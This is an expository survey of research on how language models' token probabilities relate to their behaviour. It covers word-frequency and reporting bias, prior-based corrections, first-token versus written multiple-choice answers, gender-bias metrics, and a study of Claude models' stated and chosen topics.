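The contrast score also needs two sentences whose difference in meaning is reflected in the model's predictions. In the bird example, the score for "fly" is −0.5 − (−0.3) = −0.2, while for "sing", with log-probabilities of −2.3 and −3.6, it is 1.3. These scores imply that birds can sing but can't fly. A researcher who wants to contrast liking with disliking should therefore use "love" and "hate" rather than add "not", and first check the pair on things that people clearly love or hate.

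## How word frequency distorts the results

Common words keep their advantage when a probe is reworded. A model may rank "chicken" above "squid" in a probe about favourite foods only because "chicken" appears far more often in text. Text is also a skewed record of the world, because people tend to write about what is unusual. A model could learn the frequency of every phrase in its training text perfectly and still be wrong about what people usually eat.

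### Common words start ahead

A model that had to fill a blank without seeing any other words would do best to give each word a probability equal to that word's share of the training text. These shares form the unigram distribution, which models learn early. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which language models' predictions roughly matched this distribution after about 1,000 training updates, whatever the context. The paper's own translation models went through the same stage.

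As training continues, the context gains influence, but a word's overall frequency can keep a separate place in the calculation. In the last layer of many models, the score of a word w has two parts:

s(w) = h · e_w + b_w

Here h is the vector that the model has computed from the context, e_w is a vector for the word, and the dot product h · e_w measures how well the two match. The bias term b_w is a number that the model adds for that word in every sentence. The softmax turns the sum into a product:

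p(w) ∝ exp(h · e_w) × exp(b_w)

Only the first factor depends on the context. If b_w is the logarithm of the word's share of the training text, the second factor is that share. Suppose "chicken" makes up 40 words in a million and "squid" makes up one. The second factor is then 40 times larger for "chicken", so "squid" ranks higher only if its first factor is more than 40 times that of "chicken".

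Before training their translation models, Meister and colleagues set each word's bias term to the logarithm of its share of the training text. On five of six datasets, these models translated at least as well as models with the usual starting values. When the bias terms started at zero, they stayed close to zero throughout training. Those models were nonetheless more confident about common words, so they must have stored the frequencies elsewhere.

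Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found one such place in BERT. Just before BERT compares the context vector with the vocabulary, it rescales the vector and adds a fixed vector, b_LN. If h is the vector before this addition, the score is:

s(w) = (h + b_LN) · e_w + b_w = h · e_w + (b_LN · e_w + b_w)

The part in the last brackets is the same in every sentence, so this fixed vector can act like a second bias term, raising the score of every word whose own vector points in a similar direction.

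Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 5,000 passages of web text with some tokens masked, and compared its average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the smaller BERT, the divergence was 0.20. Removing b_LN raised it to 0.39, but removing the b_w terms instead raised it only to 0.23. Without b_LN, common words became less probable and rare words more probable. The figures for the larger BERT were almost the same.

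Removing b_LN had a different effect in GPT-2, raising the mismatch from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest version but only to 0.17 in the largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, b_LN came to favour words common in those abstracts more strongly. Further training on recipes might likewise increase BERT's bias towards food words.

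Favoring common words helps a model predict text, because by Bayes' rule a word's probability in a given sentence depends partly on how common the word is overall. But this bias toward common words distorts the results when a researcher treats that probability as a measure of how much people like something.

### Text leaves out the usual

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it is true or happens. It arises because writers leave out what readers already assume. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that people write about murder more often than about breathing.

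Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether language models also have reporting bias. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things in a lifetime, from common actions like blinking to rare events like being murdered. They compared these estimates with Google's counts of phrases such as "person is eating", and with the probabilities that three models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is [MASK]."

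The phrase counts diverged from the real frequencies by 2.94, RoBERTa by 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 by 3.77 each, so all three models were less accurate than simple counting. The models gave better estimates for some everyday actions, including blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the phrase counts did. For "The person [MASK].", the larger BERT's top answers were "wins" and "died", at 11.4% each, followed by "dies". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates dying because Wikipedia has so many articles about historical figures.

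Hardly anyone would write "The person is breathing" unless there was some doubt about it, so a low probability may be a good prediction of text. The result doesn't show that BERT has learned something false about breathing, but it does mean that researchers can't read the probabilities as estimates of how often things happen.

#### Green bananas

Colours make a cleaner test because people largely agree on the colour of a banana. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, and turned the ratings into proportions. Lemons, for example, came out 73% yellow.

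The researchers then compared these proportions with phrase counts from the books and with predictions for sentences such as "Most bananas are [MASK]." They tested RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2, but not BERT. The last two columns of the table give average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order of colours:

| Objects | Number | Mentions in books with a colour (%) | Models and people | Models and book counts |
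|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour (carrot) | 198 | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| A few typical colours (apple) | 208 | 9.7 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour (shirt) | 115 | 20.3 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Books rarely mention the colour of an object that has only one typical colour, as reporting bias predicts. The models' rankings were closer to the book counts than to people's ratings. For objects with one typical colour, RoBERTa's top guess was right 42.9% of the time, and the colour that books most often gave the object was right 43.9% of the time. Paik and colleagues gave RoBERTa an advantage by using whichever template worked best for each object.

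But reporting bias may not explain the whole gap between the last two columns. It should have the largest effect on objects with one typical colour, yet the gap for those objects is only slightly larger than for shirts and cars. Overall word frequency may also contribute, because a colour word that is common throughout English tends to rank high in both the book counts and the models' predictions, whatever the object.

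Training on more text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Shwartz and Choi trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences that mention something's colour. Before this training, neither of the larger models had yellow or green among its top three colours for a tasty banana. Afterwards, both ranked green first. The models had become better at predicting the text of Wikipedia, where writers mention green bananas more than yellow ones.

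#### Larger models and pictures

Paik and colleagues concluded that learning from text alone limits what a model can understand. They supported this by comparing CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions, with RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are trained only on text. For each model, they trained a small network on 311 of the objects to predict colours from the model's internal vectors. On other objects, the predictions had an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2.

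Much larger text-only models later did well on the same objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and PaLM, two families of causal language models. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 chose the right colour for 82.3% of the objects with one typical colour, and the largest PaLM for 80.8%. Without examples, they scored 71.2% and 53.0%. The smallest GPT-3 scored about 20% with or without examples.

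With five examples, the largest models' rankings over all 521 objects were also closer to people's ratings than to the book counts. These results weaken the claim that models can't learn ordinary colours from text alone. Liu and colleagues point out that the larger models may have memorised longer passages that describe the colours, or learned that "most" signals the typical colour. Either way, a model can overcome some reporting bias if its training text contains the right evidence. The results are weak evidence about BERT, which is hundreds of times smaller than the largest GPT-3.

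None of these experiments covers food, but text about food probably has the same bias. Someone who eats rice every day has little reason to write about it and is more likely to mention a birthday cake or a failed soufflé. A sentence beginning "My favourite food is" adds another bias, since the people who write it may be those with an interesting answer.

### Do word counts cause the guesses?

A model's answers can match counts from its training text without depending on them. "Paris" and "France" often appear together because Paris is the capital of France, so the answers of a model that had learned this fact would match the counts. Changing the counts and retraining the model would test for dependence directly, but retraining is expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, instead estimated the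 effect of the counts from existing models and their training text.

They searched Wikipedia and the book collection used to train BERT, and recorded three things:

- whether the complete sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", appears in the text;
- how often the answer appears with the template, whatever the subject;
- how often the subject and the answer appear in the same sentence, whatever it says about them.

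To separate cause from correlation, Elazar and colleagues drew a diagram of what they assumed to influence what, then used it to decide which other factors to hold constant. For the last count, they took the answer that most often shares a sentence with the subject and compared it with the runner-up, using the same subject and template. They also grouped the pairs into five bands by how often they occur together. The estimated effect is:

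effect = Σ_z [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z)] × P(z)

X is 1 for the word that appears most often with the subject and 0 for the word that appears second most often. Y is 1 if the model predicts that word, and z is the frequency band. The formula compares the two words within each band and then averages the differences across bands.

The tests also included 194 templates that express a different relation but take the same type of answer. For the web browser Safari, "Apple" correctly completes "is a product of" but not "was sold to". A model that predicts "Apple" for both is relying on the pair of names rather than the words between them.

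The table gives some of the effects in percentage points:

| Model | Exact sentence in the text | Template and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| Larger BERT | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| Average of 25 retrained smaller BERTs | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| Largest ALBERT | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| Smaller RoBERTa, retrained on BERT's text | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

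The smaller BERT was about 18.5 points more likely to guess a word if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject. A model that always gave the correct answer would show an effect of 0.23 points, so knowing the facts would not produce this result. In untrained models, this effect was also close to zero. The effect of the template count was noisier, at up to 3.6 points in either direction in untrained models, but BERT's effects were well outside that range.

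Individual relations can differ greatly from the averages. In the 25 retrained BERTs, the effect of the subject and answer appearing together was nearly 58 points for capitals and manufacturers, but almost zero for occupations. RoBERTa depended more on the template and less on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be because it lacks BERT's side task of judging how two pieces of text relate.

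These estimates are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. They will be wrong if some unmeasured feature of the text affects both the counts and the guesses, and Elazar and colleagues did not test how sensitive their results are to such a feature. The 25 retrained models agree, which rules out an accident of one training run, but they all learned from the same text.

A probe such as "The Italian's favourite food is [MASK]." could have the same weakness. "Italian" and "pizza" often appear together in sentences about restaurants, so BERT might answer "pizza" without using the word "favourite". Asking what the Italian hates most would be a good check for the same reason as asking who bought Safari.

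### Correcting for frequency

The usual remedy is to divide a word's probability by its prior probability, as in the food example earlier. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tested a version of this on multiple-choice questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their score is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

score(answer) = log [ p(answer | question) / p(answer | short domain prompt) ]

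For "The bar closed because", the options include "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The domain prompt is just "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher raw probability, but mentioning the bar raised the probability of "it was 3 AM" more, so "it was 3 AM" ranked first after the correction.

Holtzman and colleagues first considered dividing an answer's probability by its probability with no prompt, but those estimates varied wildly. They instead divided by its probability after a short prompt that indicates the kind of text. For fill-in-the-blank probes, the equivalent is to divide by the answer's probability in the same template with the subject hidden. Cao and colleagues found that a template strongly influences BERT's answers even without the subject, an effect that a general list of word frequencies would miss. But this correction can't account for how often the subject and answer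 appear together.

#### What the score measures

By Bayes' rule, the score also equals the logarithm of p(question | answer) / p(question), when both probabilities are conditioned on the domain. The question is the same for every option, so the score ranks answers by how well they predict the question. Holtzman and colleagues tested this idea by putting the answer before the question, as in "It was 3 AM so the bar closed." The model then scores the same words for every option, so a rare phrase is no longer at a disadvantage.

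Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order, but left it at about −12 in the reversed order. Across all the questions, however, reversing didn't always help. The largest GPT-3 got 85.2% right with raw probabilities, 83.6% with reversed sentences and 89.2% with the corrected score. Reversing may have made the sentences less natural, which would have lowered the 83.6% figure.

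#### When the correction helps

For every model size, the corrected score was best or tied for best on at least 10 of the 16 test sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC Easy, another science set, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers in ARC Easy were stock phrases. A high prior was therefore useful evidence that an answer was correct, and dividing by the prior removed that evidence. The same could happen with foods. If people write about pizza a lot partly because so many of them like it, the word's frequency is some evidence of the food's popularity. The corrected score removes that evidence along with the distortion and measures only what the hidden part of the sentence adds.

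#### Reweighting label words

Researchers who classify reviews by comparing label words, such as "good" and "bad", can also correct for frequency. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) multiplied each label's probability by a weight to stop one label from being chosen too often. In one method, the weight was 1 divided by the label's probability when the review was left out. In the other, they chose weights that made all the labels equally probable on average over a set of unlabelled reviews.

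They tested a Flan-T5 model with six prompts and many combinations of label words. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | No correction | Input left out | Labels equal on average | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.8 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 45.2 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 |

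Finding the best possible weights required the correct answers, but the simple corrections performed almost as well without them. They also made the results more consistent. On Rotten Tomatoes, the standard deviation across prompts and label words fell from 14.0 to 1.6 points when the labels were made equally likely on average. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from a fixed advantage for one of the label words.

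Making labels equally likely on average works for reviews if about half of them are positive. It would be a poor way to rank foods, because it would make pizza and squid equally popular on average. It could still be useful for comparing groups of speakers.

Neither Liusie and colleagues nor Holtzman and colleagues tested a BERT-type model. Both measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so their gains don't show that correcting a ranking of foods brings it closer to people's preferences.

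#### How correction can promote rare words

Dividing by a very small number gives a very large one, so the correction can go too far. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Soup | Squid |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in "My favourite food is [MASK]." | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| Prior probability | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Probability divided by prior | 30 | 100 |

"Soup" is 150 times as probable as "squid" in the probe, but "squid" has the higher corrected score. Squid's lead, like sushi's in the earlier example, depends on a very small prior, which the model may not estimate well.

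A partial correction is less extreme:

score(w) = log p(w | sentence) − c × log p(w | baseline)

The ranking is uncorrected when c is 0 and fully corrected when c is 1. In this example, "squid" overtakes "soup" only when c is above about 0.8. No value is obviously right, and tuning c to match a survey has the same drawback as tuning the template.

Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 also suggest that a full correction can do harm. Removing b_LN from the smallest version, which is about the size of the smaller BERT, lowered its text's score from 0.85 to 0.01 on a scale where 1 means most like human writing. Weakening b_LN too much generally led to more proper nouns, more repetition and ungrammatical sentences. In the second-largest version, halving b_LN made the text slightly more varied without lowering its quality. Kobayashi and colleagues think that smaller models predict rare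 words less accurately, so promoting those words does more damage. They did not test whether removing b_LN from BERT improves its answers to probes.

None of these corrections solves the problem of the green banana. If a model's probabilities followed the book counts, "green" would be 4.3 times as probable as "yellow". Dividing by the prior would then put "yellow" first only if "green" were more than 4.3 times as probable as "yellow" in the baseline sentence. The counts of whole phrases are skewed, so adjusting for the frequency of single words can't restore what writers left out. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the text, such as people's ratings of the colours.

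### Favourite answers that aren't the most common words

Word frequency doesn't determine every answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 chat models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." Of the words the models gave, the favourite was also the most common in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. If the models had chosen among those words in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the favourite would have received 12% of the answers on average, but it received 63%. These results are for chat models, so they don't show how much word frequency affects a masked model's guesses.

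## Token scores compared with the text a model writes

BERT may rank "pizza" first among favourite foods, but it can't answer follow-up questions in a conversation. Researchers have therefore turned to chat models, most of them causal language models, which produce token probabilities as BERT does but can also write a reply, tell a story or choose between options. Researchers can then check whether a short probe predicts what the same model does in longer responses, though the results apply to BERT only by analogy.

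### The first token and the written answer

The usual short probe for a chat model is a multiple-choice question. The researcher compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. This is much like comparing the probabilities of a set of candidate words for a blank.

But the reply may start with something other than a letter. The probability that a reply ends up giving answer a is:

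P(a) = Σ P(t) × P(a | t), where the sum runs over every possible first token t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model asked for its favourite food starts 10% of its replies with the name of the food. In those replies, it names pizza 60% of the time and sushi 20%. The other 90% start with "As", as in "As an AI, I don't eat, but", and in those it names pizza 20% of the time and sushi 50%. Pizza is three times as likely as sushi at the first token, but the model names sushi in 47% of its full replies and pizza in 24%.

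Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They tested three sizes of Meta's chat model Llama 2 and three models from the company Mistral. The questions came from American opinion surveys and from MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. A trained classifier worked out which option each written reply had chosen. On MMLU, where the instructions asked for a single letter, the results in per cent were:

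| Model | Methods disagree | Correct, written answer | Correct, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

For the smallest Llama 2, the two methods disagreed on more than half the questions, although their accuracy differed by only six points. On the opinion questions, disagreement reached 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 and was as low as 13.3% for the largest.

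Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 refused to answer up to 51.4% of the opinion questions and every MMLU question about moral scenarios. First-token scoring still yields an option even if the model then writes that it can't answer. But considerable disagreement remained when the model did not refuse.

Stricter instructions reduced the disagreement between token scores and written answers in most models, but an example in the prompt could increase it. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% when the instructions only told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. A stray word before a probe affects BERT in much the same way as the sample answer affected these token scores.

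#### Which answer is steadier

Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is better. In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, changed the order of the options, added typing errors and swapped words, then measured how much the answers varied. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), where P(a) is the share of repeated runs that gave answer a.

Entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers are split evenly between two options. When the order of the options changed, Google's Gemma 7B had an entropy of 0.87 for its first-token answers and 0.56 for its written answers. For the smallest Llama 2, the figures were 1.04 and 0.68. For Mistral 7B, whose first token and written answer usually agreed, both were 0.52.

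The first-token method also underestimated Gemma's performance on MMLU, scoring it at 30.2% compared with 50.8% for its written answers. Gemma often started with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading a later token instead. This made the scores slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers.

### Newer tests of first-token scores

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. The most probable first token may not be an option, or it may be an option letter used as an ordinary word, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

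Their remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the next token. This makes the reply an unfinished sentence, much like a cloze probe with the blank at the end. A similar phrase raised the MMLU score of Gemma 2, a newer version with nine billion parameters, from 33.9% to 72.1%. Using an instruction in the prompt instead of the phrase raised the score to 70.2%, so the low original score came mostly from the form of the reply rather than a lack of knowledge.

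#### When the permitted answers are all unlikely

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case in which scoring only the candidate answers hid that most of the probability went elsewhere. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers.

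In one example, a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model gave "A" a probability of almost 1. The five numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths, because the model was going to answer the quoted question first. Rescaled to add up to 1, their probabilities still looked like an ordinary forecast.

Across three sizes of Qwen 3, these forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance, scoring 0.49 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62.

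Very small probabilities can still contain information. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the words "True" and "False" together typically had less than a billionth of the probability, but comparing the two gave a score of 0.66 for telling the model's correct MMLU answers from its wrong ones. A low total is therefore a reason to check the score against something else before relying on it.

#### Choosing whichever comes first

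In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied models that judge which of two texts is better. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that relies only on content should choose the same text each time. On a technical test set, Qwen 3 models began at least one of their two responses with something other than a verdict for 12% to 49% of pairs.

The main comparison included 924 such pairs. When the order of the texts changed, the first-token method switched its choice in 89.7% of them, while the written verdicts switched in 47.5%. In nearly all the first-token switches, the method had chosen whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 almost always started with a verdict, so the problem hardly arose for them.

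Depending on the judge model, up to 5.5% of replies that opened with one option ended by choosing the other. All the judge models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

#### Matching people's survey answers

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of predicting people's survey answers with language models, to see which came closest to what people said. Ten open models used descriptions of particular Americans and Germans to predict how those people had answered political surveys, producing 32 million simulated answers.

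In one method, the model wrote its choice in a fixed format that allowed only valid options. This method predicted individuals' answers significantly better than first-token probabilities did on three surveys about voting. On a fourth survey, about social change, the difference was too small to be reliable.

The written choices were also less sensitive to how the options were labelled and ordered. Among the largest models, agreement across four versions of the options was 0.74 for written choices and 0.27 for first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the model answered freely and then classified its own reply, agreement was 0.76.

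Asking the model for a percentage for each option was the best way to predict how a whole group's answers were distributed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. When playing the same person, its models gave the same answer every time to more than half of the questions, and their token probabilities were concentrated on one option. Asking a model to describe the spread of answers more than halved the error compared with adding up the answers of simulated people. Similarly, a chat model that always names pizza could still describe reasonably well how tastes vary.

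### Short bias tests and longer writing

Multiple-choice answers are still short, but in *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether short probes of gender bias predict what models write in more realistic tasks. They used three sizes of Llama 2's chat version and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

One short test used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model had to say whom "he" referred to, and then whom "she" referred to when it replaced "he". The other two tests compared the probabilities of male and female words after prompts like "accountant is".

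The longer tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a description of a fictional product user, and a short text for someone learning English. In each task, each model wrote at least 30 texts for each of 40 jobs. Lum and colleagues counted the pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

They applied the same three measures to the short and long tasks:

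- stereotype = (1/n) Σ (p_s − p_a)
- neutrality = (1/n) Σ |p_m − p_f|
- skew = (1/n) Σ (p_m − p_f)

In the first measure, p_s and p_a are the shares of results that fit and contradict the usual stereotype in the long tasks. For WinoBias, they are the probabilities of the correct answer when the sentence fits and contradicts the stereotype. In the last two measures, p_m and p_f are the shares of male and female results for each of n jobs. Two measures can give different results for the same texts. For example, a model that made every plumber a man and every nurse a woman would score 1 on neutrality but 0 on skew if there were equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs.

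Among the three sizes of Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased in all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons based on longer writing (three tasks with three measures each). Picking a size at random would identify the least biased model in about three of the nine. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

Results from the longer tasks didn't agree with each other either. A model with little bias in bedtime stories could have more in descriptions of product users, so the shortness of the probes can't fully explain the disagreement. The comparison is also coarse, because each family has only three or four models.

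#### Surnames and decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured separately what models associate with a name and how they treat a person who has it. The experiment tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames. In the short probe, the models divided 100 points among levels of social status, such as more and less prestigious universities, so the scores were written numbers instead of token probabilities.

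Upper-class surnames received between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones, depending on the model. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities whose records were identical apart from the name. In five models, the surname's effect on these scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those five included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the 62-point association.

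Across the eight models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and a strong correlation was unlikely because the decisions barely differed. The applications also contained relevant evidence, which left little reason to use the surname. A request such as "Suggest something for dinner" contains much less information, so an association with pizza might influence the answer more.

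### Bias scores and later tasks

Earlier researchers asked a similar question about models adapted to a particular task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested fixed word vectors, although it is often cited in debates about masked models. The researchers made these vectors more or less biased, then used them in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. In most conditions, bias in the vectors had no correlation or a negative correlation with bias in the program, though in a few the correlation was moderately high.

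*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and the causal model GPT-2. (This is a different Cao from the one whose study hid the subjects of factual probes.) One of its short tests was Kurita's prior-corrected score for a filled blank.

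They compared it with bias in two classifiers after fine-tuning, and with bias in text that some of the models generated. To make a masked model write, they had it fill in randomly chosen blanks. For each test, they calculated how much the scores varied between social groups, then correlated this variation across models. The correlations with the prior-corrected score were:

| Later task | Gender | Race | Religion |
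|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.58 |

These numbers change sign from one task and group to another. They would all be clearly positive if the blank-filling score predicted later bias. Some of the inconsistency arises because the tests measure different things. For example, the prior-corrected score used pleasant and unpleasant words, while two of the later tasks concerned toxic language and one concerned hate speech.

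Cao and colleagues tested this explanation with another short measure, based on word vectors. Replacing its pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones raised its correlation with toxicity in generated text from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender, but left it at 0.41 for race, so matching the subject of the two tests doesn't always help.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) also examined BERT-type models and found that different templates and measures often gave incompatible scores. The measures did not correlate with unfair treatment in later tasks. If two short probes of the same model disagree, at least one must be a poor guide to what the model does later.

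### Stated interests and chosen topics

Bias tests compare models with each other, but a preference should also be consistent within one model. If a chat model writes that it likes discussing philosophy, it should tend to choose philosophy over other topics. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested this with three Claude models from Anthropic. They wanted to find ways to measure the welfare of AI systems, if such systems can have any.

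The researchers first asked each model 300 times, using three wordings, what it would like to talk about. "Consciousness" was among the most common themes for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 often mentioned AI and creativity.

The models then explored a text-based virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room's letters were about the model's stated interests, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The rooms changed positions between sessions. Each model toured all four rooms, then chose freely where to go and what to read.

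In other sessions, Tagliabue and Dung introduced coins after the model had read four letters. In the cost condition, entering the favoured room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In the reward condition, the favoured room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. Each model had ten sessions per condition, with these average results:

| Model | Favoured topic, free choice (% of letters) | Favoured topic, cost condition (% of letters) | Favoured letters, reward condition | Critical letters, reward condition |
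|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

A model that could choose freely and had no preference would read about 25% of its letters in each room. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the share on their stated interests was far higher, so their choices matched what they had said. Sonnet 3.7 had also named favourite topics, but its share was close to chance.

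Prices and rewards weakened the agreement. Opus 4 still read more favoured letters than critical ones when the criticism room paid ten times as much, but the other two models did not. The coins had no use in the experiment, and the models sometimes misunderstood the rules. Some models repeatedly entered the room that paid the most and collected coins without reading anything. A model could therefore have moved away from the favoured room because it was confused or interested in the coins, rather than because it liked the topic less.

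The agreement under free choice is the most direct evidence here that a stated preference can predict a choice. However, any model might have chosen the favoured letters, because of how they were written or because their topics were more engaging than repetitive tasks. Giving one model the favourite topics of another would test this. The experiment compared written statements with choices, so it doesn't show whether token probabilities would have predicted either.

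#### A questionnaire with irrelevant instructions

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the three Claude models and one Llama-based model a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, on which total scores can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178. When they told it to put its reply inside a code block, its average rose to 204. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it had to rate an unrelated dialogue first.

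Opus 4's answers were consistent within each version of the questionnaire but differed between versions. Someone who used only one version could easily mistake the result for a stable trait. BERT's personality scores had similarly shifted depending on the text placed before the questions. The stated interests in the first experiment may be more reliable, because several themes recurred across all three wordings and the choices provided an independent check.

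### When a short score is likely to match behaviour

If a reply already begins "My favourite food is" and the next token completes the answer, that token's probability is also the probability that the model will write that food, as long as the software picks each token according to the model's unaltered probabilities. Generating the reply many times and counting the foods would give the same numbers, apart from chance variation. The token probabilities and the counts can differ when the model is free to write something before its answer, or when the answer is longer than one token.

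Results from the two tests also tend to agree more closely when both use the same material. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparison with word lists taken from the later tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but remained weak or absent for detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in a later task when both were measured on the same dataset. When the internal measure was calculated on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in later bias.

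*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger agreement in four causal models trained to follow instructions. Both tests used the WinoBias sentences. The first compared the probabilities of two jobs as continuations, and the second used a multiple-choice question. Both tests scored each job by how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. In every model, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94.

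This doesn't contradict Lum's results, because Sivakumar and colleagues compared 40 jobs within each model, while Lum's team compared whole models. A model can link the same jobs with men in both tests and still show much less bias overall in one of them. In the largest Llama 3 model, average bias was 22% in the token scores and 10% in the answers to multiple-choice questions. A short food probe might likewise predict which foods a model tends to name, without showing how strongly the model favours them or whether it favours them more than another model does.

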